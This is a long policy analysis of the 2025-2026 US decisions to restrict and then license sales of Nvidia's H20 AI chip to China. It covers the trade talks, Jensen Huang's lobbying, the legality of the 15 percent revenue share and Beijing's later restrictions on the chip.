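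### Dependence on Taiwan

Ben Thompson made the broadest argument for sales in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, published in Stratechery in February 2025, before the government restricted the H20. He argued that a war over Taiwan would probably destroy the factories of TSMC, which makes the world's most advanced chips. China therefore has a strong reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs those chips. Export controls weaken this reason by pushing China to manage without TSMC, while American AI companies remain dependent on it. Thompson also feared that if the United States developed decisive military AI while China had no access to advanced chips, Beijing might attack sooner.

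His proposal went far beyond the H20. He wanted to let Huawei make chips at TSMC and let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best products, while tightening the controls on chipmaking equipment. He admitted that this "does, without question, unleash China in terms of AI". He later wrote on Stratechery that ending the ban might be a mistake, and hoped that people who wanted more controls would accept that they could be wrong too.

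Schneider thought AI chips would be about the twelfth thing a Chinese leader would consider when deciding whether to go to war, after such things as the state of the military and America's willingness to fight. He added that a large American lead in AI might deter an attack by making it less likely to succeed. Heim accepted Thompson's argument "on the margin".

Miller replied that most of the advanced chips Taiwan sells to China are for smartphones and PCs, and only a small share are AI chips. Heim noted that nearly all Chinese companies could still have other kinds of chips made at TSMC. China would therefore lose a lot from TSMC's destruction even if it never bought another H20. H20s already in Chinese data centers would also keep running after an invasion, so they would deter an invasion less than a need for future deliveries would.

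These replies greatly weaken the argument as a reason to sell the H20, but they do not refute Thompson's wider proposal. Letting Huawei use TSMC again would create much more dependence than selling a million H20s, but it would also weaken the controls much more. Chip specifications cannot test the forecast that this dependence would prevent a war.

### Did each H20 cost an American buyer a chip?

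Opponents also made an economic argument. The 20 signatories wrote that "more chips for China means fewer chips for the U.S.", because the H20 needs many of the same components and factories as Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation. They noted that Blackwell chips had reportedly sold out until the last quarter of 2025.

The argument fails for H20s that Nvidia had already built, because keeping them in a warehouse would not have given American companies any Blackwell chips. The H20 had almost no market outside China, and Huang said in May that Nvidia could not repurpose the inventory, though Kress said it reused some materials.

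Making new H20s probably did delay some other chips. S&P Global (2025) cited a report by The Information that Nvidia had told Chinese customers it could not quickly make more H20s because TSMC lacked capacity. According to Wu's *H20 Back in the Chinese Market*, Nvidia ordered another 300,000 from TSMC at the end of July, despite heavy backlogs there. That is about 8 percent of the 3.6 million Blackwell chips that Rhodium Group counted as shipped in 2025 by July, so the effect was modest unless Nvidia went on to make a million or more H20s.

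The argument also applies to any foreign buyer, since a chip for a data center in Saudi Arabia uses the same scarce capacity. The signatories needed their security argument as well to justify singling out China.

### How much depended on the facts?

Better facts could have changed some minds. Heim's main request was to limit the quantity, and he said that selling a few thousand or even 200,000 H20s would be very different from selling a million. His comparison with Huawei relied on the official estimate, which was probably much too low. But corrected figures could not have settled the dispute, because most of the case for sales did not depend on them.

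Rhodium Group listed six assumptions behind the administration's position. Sorted by kind, they are mostly forecasts:

| Assumption behind the decision to sell | Kind |
|---|---|
| Washington will allow better chips as Huawei improves | Forecast about Washington |
| Washington will keep its controls on chipmaking equipment | Forecast about Washington |
| Chinese companies will value Nvidia's better technology more than independence from the United States | Forecast about Chinese companies |
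| Beijing will not force them toward domestic chips | Forecast about Beijing |
| China's inference capacity does not matter for chip controls | Choice of aim |
| Washington will keep working to block Huawei abroad | Forecast about Washington |

Measuring an H20 can't confirm any of these claims. Benchmarks can show how far Huawei's products lag behind Nvidia's, but not how much performance Alibaba would give up to protect itself from the next ban.

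Leicht and Heim agreed about the chip but weighed the policy differently. Both thought the H20 was poor for training and very good for inference, and both expected China to build its own chip industry whatever the US did. Leicht was more concerned about the danger of provoking the Chinese government, while Heim was more concerned about the danger of giving China more computing power in the next few years.

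In August, Moolenaar proposed holding China's total AI computing power to 10 percent of the American level, LatestLY reported. Analysts can estimate how many H20s fit under such a limit once a government has chosen it, but they can't derive the 10 percent figure from the hardware.

The two sides also disagreed about whether a security control may serve as a bargaining tool. In a late July letter, Krishnamoorthi and Meeks argued that using export controls as leverage in trade talks would "undermine the core purpose" of protecting national security (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi and Meeks to Trump Administration*, 2025). Heim would have accepted H20 sales in return for a good enough security concession, but he did not consider a share of Nvidia's revenue to be one.

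Heim's position also depended on how soon AI might become decisive. If it did not do so within four or five years, he said, selling H20s would do little harm, because much better chips would have replaced them by then. He was unsure how important AI would be by that time, and opposed the sales to limit the damage if it turned out to matter a great deal.

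## Why was the decision reversed in July 2025?

On July 14, 2025, Nvidia announced that the US government would license the H20 for sale in China, three months after it had stopped those sales. Officials said the next day that the change was part of a trade deal. Newspapers credited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had met President Trump four days before the announcement, but their accounts of the meeting relied on unnamed sources. Officials also argued that selling the chip was good strategy.

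### From Geneva to the first licenses

- **Early May:** American and Chinese negotiators meet in Geneva and postpone steep tariff increases.
- **Late May:** The United States restricts exports of chip-design software, aircraft parts and chemicals to China.
- **June:** Negotiators meet in London. The United States agrees to ease some export controls, and China agrees to ease its restrictions on rare earths.
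- **June 27:** China's Commerce Ministry says the two sides have "further confirmed the details".
- **July 2:** The United States lifts the license requirement for design software.
- **July 10:** Huang meets Trump at the White House.
- **July 14:** Nvidia announces that it will get licenses for the H20.
- **August 1:** Reuters reports that the government has not yet issued any.
- **August 6:** Huang meets Trump again.
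- **August 8:** A US official says that the Commerce Department has begun issuing licenses.

Fortune (2025) gives the dates of the talks. *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025) and S&P Global give the dates of the software controls.

In late June, it was unclear whether the US-China trade deal covered AI chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the deal signed and sealed, but Zafar noted in *US-China Trade Deal “Signed and Sealed,” Says Lutnick* that nobody had said whether it included semiconductors. China's ministry said only that Washington would lift "a series of restrictive measures". In July, AMD received assurances similar to those Nvidia had received, according to TechCentral.

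### Was the H20 traded for rare earths?

Rare earths are metals used in magnets for phones, electric cars and weapons. China supplies about 90 percent of them, and Gordon writes that its suspension of exports in the spring froze industries in the United States and Europe. The Trump administration therefore badly needed something to offer China in exchange for rare earths.

Rhodium Group distinguishes foundational controls, which are meant to hold back China's chip and AI industries, from transactional ones, which are meant for bargaining. It calls the restriction on design software transactional, and asks which kind the H20 control was. Officials gave these answers:

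| Date (2025) | Official | Statement about the H20 |
|---|---|---|
| June, after the London talks | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, to Congress | A "very upper-end chip" that the government had restricted. The deal was not a quid pro quo. |
| July 15 | Bessent, on Bloomberg TV | A "negotiating chip" in Geneva and London. China could buy it if Huawei already had an equivalent. |
| July 15 | Lutnick, to Reuters and CNBC | Part of the deal on magnets |
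| July 15 | White House AI adviser David Sacks, on a Bloomberg podcast | A "heavily deprecated chip" and part of the overall trade negotiation |
| August 13 | Bessent, on Bloomberg TV | Negotiable because it raised no national security issue |

Most of these statements appear in Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). The last is from a later Export Compliance Daily article (2025).

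The statements of July 15 are the best evidence for a trade, because three senior officials made them publicly on the same day. Lutnick was the most specific, saying "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," though he gave no details (Reuters, carried by Malay Mail, 2025). He also said on CNBC that the United States had told China, as part of that deal, that it would start selling the chips again (NTD, *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks*, 2025).

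Bessent's answers in June are hard to reconcile with this. When a member of Congress asked whether the government planned to ease controls on advanced chips, he said it had "done just the opposite" and gave the H20 restriction as his example. If American negotiators had already promised to release the chip, that answer was misleading. If they had not, the two sides can at most have discussed the H20 in London, and any promise must have come later, perhaps when they confirmed the details at the end of June. The public statements don't show which is true.

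Bessent also had a reason to change his account, since by July it sounded better to call the reversal a concession in return for magnets than a favor to a company. Rhodium Group noted that officials first claimed in July that the original ban was meant as a bargaining chip.

The government imposed the design-software controls during the dispute and withdrew them within weeks, so the truce was enough to undo some export controls. But when it lifted them on July 2, it announced nothing about the H20. If both concessions belonged to the same deal, something delayed the H20 by another 12 days, and Huang met with Trump during that time.

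Chinese officials did not confirm a trade either. On July 15 a Foreign Ministry spokesperson only repeated China's objection to the "weaponizing" of technology and trade. A few weeks later, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia about possible security risks in the H20, which is hard to reconcile with China having just bargained for the chip. China may have wanted the United States to give up a control more than it wanted the chips. Its negotiators reportedly asked for looser limits on high-bandwidth memory, which the H20 contains.

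Outside experts mostly accepted the link. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, wrote that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded." Tahra Hoops of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told S&P Global that the United States was "essentially being forced to trade away export controls" because it lacked its own supply of essential materials. These comments show that a trade was plausible, but they are interpretations of what officials had said and add no evidence about the negotiations.

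### Huang's meetings with Trump

There is little public information about what Huang and Trump discussed on July 10. The sources for Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Meets With Trump Ahead of CEO’s China Trip* (2025) declined to discuss the agenda. According to The Next Platform's *The Art Of The GPU Deal* (2025), neither Nvidia nor the White House would say afterwards what the two men had discussed. Nvidia wrote in its announcement that Huang had reaffirmed the company's support for Trump's efforts to create jobs and bring manufacturing to the United States. It also reported the government's assurance about licenses, but did not connect that assurance to Huang's statement of support.

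The New York Times published the fullest account. OODA Loop's excerpt, *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*, describes Huang as a "globe-trotting negotiator" who traveled with Trump, testified before Congress and courted allies in the White House. Two people familiar with the July meeting told the newspaper that Huang argued for making American technology the global standard, while Sacks sat nearby and supported him. By the end of the nearly hour-long meeting, Trump had said the chips could return to China.

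The Financial Times also reported that Trump changed his mind after Huang lobbied him in person, according to The Sun (Malaysia). Quartz adds that Huang reportedly lobbied Lutnick as well. Agreement between two newspapers is fairly good evidence, but they may have relied on the same anonymous sources, and people close to Nvidia or Sacks would have had an interest in crediting Nvidia or Sacks with the reversal.

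The dates fit this account well. The announcement came four days after Huang met Trump in July, and the government began issuing licenses two days after they met again in August. Profit's *US clears Nvidia to resume H20 chip exports to China*, a version of a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources for the August meeting and an unnamed US official for the licenses.

But Huang's access to Trump had not prevented the license requirement in April, which came five days after Huang's dinner at Mar-a-Lago. Business Standard (2025) lists a meeting at Mar-a-Lago among Huang's responses to the ban. If it means this dinner, it has the order wrong. Between April and July, the United States and China agreed to a truce, so Huang's request now fit Trump's trade policy.

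The August meeting is also an ambiguous case of lobbying, because Huang reportedly agreed there to give the government a share of Nvidia's revenue from the sales in return (DW, citing several newspapers).

### Nvidia's lobbying budget

American companies have to disclose every quarter how much they spend on lobbying. Nvidia's figures for 2025 were:

| Quarter | Nvidia's lobbying spending | Main H20 events |
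|---|---|---|
| January to March | $940,000 | Members of Congress ask for a restriction |
| April to June | $620,000 | The government requires a license |
| July to September | $1.9 million | The government promises licenses and begins to issue them |
| October to December | about $1.45 million | The government decides to allow sales of the more powerful H200 |

The first two figures come from Axios (2025) and the third from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Quiver Quantitative, which tracks lobbying filings, lists the last as $1.44 million in one entry and $1.46 million in another. The total is $4.9 million, which agrees with *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Nvidia spent $640,000 the year before.

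Nvidia's lobbying spending rose sevenfold in 2025, but the quarterly figures make this a poor explanation for the reversal. Spending fell by a third in the quarter after the government imposed the restriction. It then tripled in the third quarter, but only the first two weeks of that quarter came before the announcement. If Nvidia spent evenly across the quarter, it spent about $290,000 in those two weeks.

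Other companies spent more on lobbying than Nvidia. AMD, which was also trying to recover its Chinese sales, spent $1.1 million in the second quarter, and Meta spent $5.8 million. Axios remarked at the time that Nvidia was getting its way in Washington while spending less than other large technology companies.

Nvidia's third-quarter lobbying filing (U.S. Senate, *Lobbying Report*, 2025) lists five lobbyists, and Huang is not one of them. Four reported earlier government jobs, including Stewart Barber, who worked for the US Trade Representative and the White House during Trump's first term, and Zach Isakowitz, who worked at the Treasury. The lobbyists contacted Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments, the National Security Council and several other agencies about export controls.

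The filing gives no dates for these contacts, so it can't show whether they came before the reversal. It also lists the annual defense bill and the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require chipmakers to verify where their chips are. Some of the extra money probably went toward lobbying on these bills. If lobbying changed the H20 decision, Huang's personal access to Trump and his alliance with Sacks probably mattered much more than the lobbying budget.

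### Did officials accept the strategic case?

Besides trade, Lutnick, Sacks and Bessent all cited the strategic aim of keeping customers on American technology. Bessent warned that other countries could adopt Huawei's chips instead of American ones, which he called a "digital Belt and Road", after China's program of building infrastructure abroad.

Rhodium Group observed that these officials were repeating Nvidia's basic argument. They could have sincerely believed it, even if a company with an obvious interest had persuaded them. The Times described Huang's White House allies as people who had already quietly supported global business, so Sacks may well have believed the argument before Huang made it.

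Bessent's descriptions of the H20, however, changed more than one would expect if technical or strategic analysis had driven the decision. He called the chip very upper-end in June, said in July that China might already have an equivalent, and said in August that it raised no security issue at all, though the chip itself had not changed. None of the three officials explained in these remarks why the supercomputer risk the government had cited in April had gone away.

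Bessent's test of whether Huawei had an equivalent chip was reasonable, and the supercomputer rule contains a similar test. But on July 15 he described this as a question the government would have to judge, a day after Nvidia announced that it was certain to get its licenses. Either the government had already made that judgment in private, or the judgment did not affect the outcome.

The government's own statements about Huawei also made the test hard to pass. The Commerce Department's estimate of Huawei's output was low, and S&P Global reported that BIS still presumed in its guidance that Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D violated US export rules. The administration was citing as a substitute a product that it was trying to keep off the market. This is not a strict contradiction, because a chip can violate American rules and still be available in China.

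The administration as a whole had not adopted the idea of keeping China dependent on American suppliers either. In July, BIS was drafting measures that conflicted with it, according to Rhodium Group. One would have made it harder for TSMC and the Korean memory makers to run their factories in China, and another would have extended export bans to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told a Fortune conference that month that there was "no real leadership on this issue with the White House now".

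### What did BIS and the other agencies do?

BIS's technical staff had helped prepare the April restriction, but there is no public sign that they prepared the reversal. The government published no technical finding with the reversal. It did not have to because, as Rhodium Group noted, no final rule had followed the April letter. By contrast, when BIS opened the way for the H200 in January 2026, it issued a rule that set security requirements for applicants.

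Normally, a company applies for a license and BIS then consults other agencies, including the Defense and Energy departments. The agencies may propose conditions, and committees settle disagreements. Here, the government promised the licenses before that process could have run. Nvidia announced both that it "is filing applications" and that the government had assured it of approval. Reviewers could still have added conditions to the licenses, but they can hardly have decided whether to grant them.

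According to several accounts, specialists had little influence at BIS. Reviewing agencies told GAO, the auditing office of Congress, that BIS sometimes removed agreed license conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), a Reuters story in Maritime Professional, cites anonymous sources who said that staff had difficulty getting permission from BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, to attend meetings with other agencies.

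A Bloomberg investigation from spring 2026, published in Transport Topics as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, drew on more than 20 anonymous sources. They said Kessler insisted on being able to veto nearly every license and Lutnick often demanded the final word. Lutnick's predecessors had rarely weighed in on individual applications. A person familiar with the bureau's operations called the account of Lutnick's involvement false. A White House spokesman, speaking on the record, defended a "nimble and hands-on approach".

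None of these reports is specifically about how BIS reviewed the H20. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the sales, asked BIS whether the committees that settle disputes between agencies were still meeting regularly (Senate Banking Committee (2026)). Her question does not show that they had stopped meeting by July 2025.

The wait for the licenses is more informative. The first ones came 25 days after Nvidia's announcement, less than any of the reported averages. BIS averaged 38 days per application in fiscal 2023, and Warren's letter gives an average of 62 days for 2025. An industry survey cited in Transport Topics found that chip companies waited 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, even for exports to allies such as Canada and Japan. Maritime Professional still presented the H20 as the most prominent product held up by BIS's backlog, and the Financial Times reported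 that Nvidia was frustrated by a three-week delay.

The H20 licenses therefore came unusually fast for an agency in this condition, especially for such a sensitive product. The wait seemed long only because the government had already promised to grant them. Wccftech's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Meets President Trump Amidst Talks Of ‘Kill Switches’* reports that AMD was also still waiting in early August, so the delay was not limited to Nvidia. The approvals came right after Huang's meeting with the president, which suggests that they depended more on senior officials than on technical reviewers.

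### Which explanation is best supported?

Trade bargaining is the explanation with the strongest evidence on the record. Three officials described it publicly, the government lifted other controls as part of the same truce, and China's rare earth restrictions gave Washington a clear reason to make concessions. Its main weaknesses are that Bessent denied it in June and that China has not confirmed it. It also doesn't explain why the government cleared the H20 later than the design software, or why the licenses came in the week of Huang's second visit.

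Huang's lobbying explains those dates better, but almost all the direct evidence for it comes from anonymous sources. Most likely, the truce made Trump willing to give up export controls, and Huang persuaded him that the H20 restriction should be one of them. Huang had already failed to prevent the restriction in April, and without the truce he would have been asking Trump to make a concession to China in the middle of a trade war. The government had plenty of other controls to trade, so it might have offered China something else if Huang had not lobbied for the H20.

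The strategic case is the least supported as a separate cause, because officials published no analysis and changed their description of the chip to suit the occasion. But it can't be fully separated from the lobbying, since Huang made that case when he lobbied Trump on July 10, if the Times's sources are right. It may also have made a trade concession easier to accept, because an official who thought that selling the H20 helped the United States would see no loss in offering it to China.

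Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, went further, telling Gordon that decisions on what to ban now came from "political whim and personalist politics" rather than careful estimates of the effect on China's military. The public record fits her description, but there may have been a classified assessment. Neither government has released the terms that American negotiators offered China in June, which would show whether the H20 was already part of the deal when Huang went to the White House.

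## Was the 15 percent payment lawful, and was it ever collected?

President Trump described the revenue share at a press conference on August 11, 2025, three days after news of the first licenses. According to Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025), he had wanted 20 percent of Nvidia's H20 sales in China, and Jensen Huang had bargained him down to 15. An unnamed source in Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, AMD Reach Deal to Give US a Cut* (2025) said AMD would pay the same share of its revenue from the MI308.

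Little else about the terms is public. Nvidia would not discuss them and said only that it follows the rules the government sets. Gordon reported that two days after the press conference, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the deal a "beta test" and asked why the government should not expand it beyond chips.

For a chip made in Taiwan, the lesser-known ban on export license fees is probably a bigger legal obstacle to the payment than the Constitution's ban on export taxes. Most of the early criticism of the payment relied on the export tax ban.

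### The ban on export taxes

Article I, section 9 of the Constitution reads: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." It binds Congress as well as the president, so a new law could not cure a violation. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) summarizes how the Supreme Court has applied it:

- Congress may not tax bills of lading (documents that accompany a shipment) for exported goods, because every shipment needs one.
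- It may not tax marine insurance on export shipments. The Court has ruled this way twice.
- It may tax a company's entire net income, even if the company mainly exports, because such a tax is not aimed at exports.
- The government may charge exporters a user fee if it pays for a government service and roughly matches how much of that service they use.

In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports that Congress had called a user fee. It did so because the charge "bears the indicia of a tax", according to the ruling as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*

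The 15 percent share looks like a tax by these standards. Unlike a general income tax, it applied only to sales in China, and it would have grown with those sales regardless of what BIS spent reviewing an application. Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune (2025) that he could not see how anyone could call it a user fee. A docking fee at a government port pays for the use of the port, but Nvidia would get no comparable service for its money. CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* doubted that charging a share of revenue instead of a fee per chip would make a difference in court.

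The government's best answer is that the clause protects goods "exported from any State", and TSMC makes the H20 in Taiwan. Nvidia says it stores a substantial portion of its products in Hong Kong and distributes them from there. An H20 shipped from Taiwan to China is not exported from an American state, although US export controls still cover it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed the deal, accepted that this weakens the constitutional objection. The Supreme Court has not directly decided the point, according to Dong's *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026).

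Peter Harrell, a White House economic official under President Biden, said that the Constitution "flatly forbids export taxes" (Computing's *Nvidia, AMD strike deal to pay 15% of China chip sales*). He is right about exports from the United States, but the ban may not apply to the H20.

### The ban on license fees

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues licenses, has its own ban on fees. It provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application (50 U.S.C. § 4815(c)). This ban doesn't depend on where the chips ship from, so the Taiwan argument doesn't get around it.

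The government could argue that the money was due on sales, after BIS had finished considering the application, or that the payment was a separate agreement. Kendler, a former official now at the law firm Mayer Brown, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the legal authority was "murky, even if these are side deals outside the licensing process". The words "in connection with" are broad, and Trump himself connected the payment to the licenses when he said, in the remark that Dong quotes, that if he was going to grant them, he wanted Huang to "pay us as a country something".

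According to the Congressional Research Service, no court appears to have interpreted the fee ban, so a ruling would be hard to predict. A ruling would also be harder to get than usual, because the act blocks the ordinary procedure for challenging BIS's decisions in court. Dong argues that judges can still hear a claim that an agency broke a specific, "clear and mandatory" prohibition. Plaintiffs in two earlier cases against BIS could not identify such a prohibition, but section 4815(c) fits that description well.

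Dong's remaining objection concerns the separation of powers. Only Congress can impose taxes, and in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* the Supreme Court distinguished fees that cover the cost of a service from charges that raise general revenue. An agency needs authority from Congress for either kind. The Court enforced that requirement against the president in February 2026, when it held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that an emergency powers law did not let him impose tariffs. The government published no rule for the 15 percent share, so it never had to name a law that authorized the payment.

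### Could it have been voluntary?

In August 2025, Nvidia told investors that US officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent. If the government only expected the money, it could argue that it charged nothing and that any payment would be a voluntary gift, which is neither a tax nor a fee.

Calling the payment a gift is a weak defense on the facts, because the officials who expected the money also controlled the licenses. A company that pays for permission it cannot otherwise get is not making a gift in any ordinary sense. Nvidia did not treat the payment as a gift either. It warned in the same filing that any request for a percentage of revenue could lead to litigation and raise its costs.

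In practice, though, the vagueness protected the government, because opponents had no regulation, bill or published contract to ask a court to strike down.

According to the Tax Policy Center, a research group, officials also seemed inclined to present the government as a kind of business partner. A partner normally contributes money or work, but the government offered Nvidia only permission to sell.

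### Who could sue?

Nvidia and AMD would have had the simplest case for challenging the payment in court, since they were supposed to pay it. But the Congressional Research Service pointed out that if they won, the government could refuse the licenses. Nvidia also had a stock of H20s with almost no other buyers, so selling them and keeping 85 percent of the price was much better than keeping the chips. Gulf Today (2025) noted that other companies that might fear a similar charge on their own exports would probably have to wait until one harmed them before they could sue.

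Dong, who works for an advocacy group that brings lawsuits over technology risks, thinks many others could sue. In federal court, a plaintiff has to show a concrete injury that the government's action caused and that a ruling could repair. Her candidates include:

- companies that compete with Nvidia in China, such as Huawei and Cambricon
- cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, who might buy chips instead
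- AI companies whose Chinese rivals would get more computing power
- American customers who might wait longer or pay more for Nvidia's chips

The licenses, not the payment, would injure all of these companies. Their cases therefore depend on Dong's premise that the government would not have issued the licenses without the money. Otherwise, striking down the payment would not remedy their injury. The premise is doubtful for the H20, because the government promised the licenses in July, weeks before anyone reported a payment.

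Two groups avoid this problem because the payment itself would harm them. Chinese buyers could object if Nvidia raised its prices to cover the 15 percent, but Dong expects they would rather pay than risk losing the chips. States that tax Nvidia's profits could object if the payment reduced those profits.

In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service mentioned only one lawsuit. Two Nvidia shareholders had sued the company in Delaware that January, after Trump announced a similar arrangement for the more powerful H200. They cited the ban on license fees but asked only for access to company records.

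### What Nvidia sold and what it owed

Nvidia's filings show how little there was to collect:

- **August 2025:** Nvidia has licenses for certain Chinese customers but has shipped nothing under them. The government has published no regulation requiring the 15 percent.
- **November 2025:** Licensed H20 sales have reached about $50 million, according to a summary of the filing by Game Industry Library (2025).
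- **February 2026:** The total is about $60 million, according to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*.
- **August 2026:** Nvidia writes that China restricted the sales and that it was "unable to sell our H20 inventory".

Capital Brief reported that in August 2025 Nvidia had hoped to sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the next quarter. At IFP's price of $12,000 per chip, $60 million buys 5,000 H20s, compared with about 1.3 million ordered in early 2025. In the quarter before the licenses, Nvidia sold about $650 million worth, more than ten times that $60 million, to a single customer outside China.

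The most that Nvidia can have owed on these sales is easy to calculate:

$60 million × 0.15 = $9 million

At the 20 percent Trump first wanted, the payment would have been $12 million instead of $9 million, so Huang's bargaining saved Nvidia $3 million at most. Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was $115.8 billion, or about $9 million every ten minutes. The federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, so $9 million would cover about 40 seconds of its spending.

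The sum would have been larger if sales had gone as planned, but still small beside the budget:

| Licensed sales | Basis | 15 percent share | Compared with a year's federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 million | Nvidia's actual H20 sales under the licenses | $9 million | 0.0001% |
| $5 billion | Top of Nvidia's range for one quarter | $750 million | 0.01% |
| $16 billion | Chinese orders reported in April 2025 | $2.4 billion | 0.03% |
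| $50 billion | Huang's figure for the whole Chinese market | $7.5 billion | 0.1% |

Computing, which also worked out the $7.5 billion figure, thought that about half of it was more realistic.

There is no public evidence that Nvidia paid even the $9 million. When Nvidia described the H20 licenses in February and August 2026, it mentioned neither the 15 percent nor a contract, although it discussed the 25 percent tariff that the government had put on the H200. The closest it came was a general warning in the August 2026 filing that licenses may "include financial or economic requirements". Those words were not in its warning a year earlier, but they could equally refer to the tariff. The government probably never formally demanded the payment it expected from the H20 sales, though a private payment this small would be easy to miss in the accounts of a company as large as Nvidia.

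AMD's share would be in addition to the $9 million. Nvidia's licensed sales were so small that AMD could easily have owed more than Nvidia, but it is unclear whether AMD paid anything.

The small amount also weakens the case a state could bring. If Nvidia had paid the full $9 million and deducted it from its profits, California, with a corporate tax rate of 8.84 percent, would have lost at most about $800,000 in tax revenue. The actual figure would have been lower, because the state taxes only part of Nvidia's income.

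### A payment does not change the chip

Even a lawful payment would have faced a security objection. In April 2025 the government had told Nvidia that H20s might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Giving the Treasury 15 percent of the price would not have reduced that risk, because it would not have changed how fast the chip computes or reads its memory. The government therefore had no security reason to ask for the payment, whether or not it considered the risk acceptable.

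Other license conditions can reduce a risk. BIS could have limited the number of chips, excluded certain buyers or required checks on where the chips were. A charge might reduce sales a little by raising the price, but nobody defended the 15 percent on that basis, and lower sales would also reduce what the government collected.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, argued that export decisions should rest on the best available security analysis and that mixing in revenue was "a bad mistake". Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that putting a price on security concerns signaled to China and America's allies that US principles were negotiable "for the right fee". Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compared risking security for tax revenue to cutting the defense budget.

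The reply is that the government had already decided to allow the sales for other reasons. Ray Wang, a chip analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Gordon that the licenses came out of the trade truce and that the 15 percent was an add-on, an "opportunity to raise government revenue". On this view, critics should direct their security objection at the July decision, which the payment made neither better nor worse.

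The dates mostly support Wang. Officials gave trade and strategic reasons in July and did not mention a payment. It is less clear whether the payment affected the release of the licenses in August. Gordon dates the agreement to the weekend of August 9 and 10, after the first licenses. If Huang agreed at his August 6 meeting with Trump, as other newspapers reported, the agreement to pay may have ended the wait for licenses even though it did not cause the July reversal.

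The add-on account would help the government against Dong's competitors, who need to show that the payment caused the licenses. But it would weaken the government's argument that the payment was not a tax, because a charge with no security purpose is hard to describe as anything but a way to raise revenue.

It also doesn't address Representative John Moolenaar's warning against a precedent that gives the government an incentive to license technology that improves China's AI. When the government takes a percentage of revenue, it collects more by approving more chips, or more expensive ones. The $9 million that Nvidia might have owed is too small to be much of an incentive, but in August 2025 officials could reasonably have hoped for as much as $750 million a quarter from the H20 alone.

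## What happened after sales were allowed again?

The United States began licensing H20 sales to China in August 2025, but the Chinese government then restricted them, and Nvidia sold only about $60 million worth of the chips. In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of a much stronger chip, the H200. The first H200s reached China in the summer of 2026 and brought Nvidia $2.4 billion in a single quarter. In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

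### Beijing's objections to the H20

On July 14, 2025, Nvidia announced that it would get licenses. On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20, meaning hidden functions that would let an outsider track the chip or switch it off.

In its August 2026 quarterly filing, Nvidia (2026) attributed the suspicion of the H20 to proposals by members of Congress for mandatory features in AI chips. One of these was the Chip Security Act, the bill on verifying where chips are. According to Nvidia, the Chinese government then publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which discouraged customers from buying it. Nvidia denied that its chips contain such vulnerabilities.

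The timing makes the accusation doubtful, because Nvidia designed the H20 in 2023, well before the bill, and Congress had not passed the bill. But a buyer can't check every function of a chip with billions of transistors, and software updates can add some functions later, so Nvidia had no easy way to prove its denial. Beijing also had a reason to raise the issue whatever it believed, because doubts about Nvidia's chips helped Chinese suppliers.

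Besides the concerns about what the H20 might contain, Nvidia faced a complaint from a second Chinese regulator. On September 15, 2025, China's antitrust authority published a preliminary finding about Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. China had approved the purchase on certain terms. According to Nvidia, the authority found that the company had broken those terms by following US export controls, because this meant offering Chinese customers degraded products.

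### Why the orders did not come

Fortune reported that in August 2025 Nvidia hoped to ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth, or 1 to 2.5 percent of what it had hoped to ship.

On Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. The August 2026 filing mentions only one reason, that the Chinese government restricted the sales.

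The later explanation is more convincing. In early April 2025, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered $16 billion worth of H20s. Huawei's chips did not improve enough in the next few months to eliminate that demand, and Huawei could not have made enough of them anyway. But the Chinese government's attitude had changed, and some buyers may also have worried that Washington would cut them off again. Nvidia had a reason to stress competition because it wanted permission to sell better chips. In the same passage, Kress complained that Nvidia could not ship "more competitive" products to China.

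### What this did to the forecasts

The decision to allow sales rested partly on the assumption, listed by Rhodium Group, that the Chinese government would not force companies toward domestic chips. That assumption proved wrong within weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's forecast that Chinese developers would become addicted to American technology depended on it, because developers can't come to rely on chips that their government keeps them from buying.

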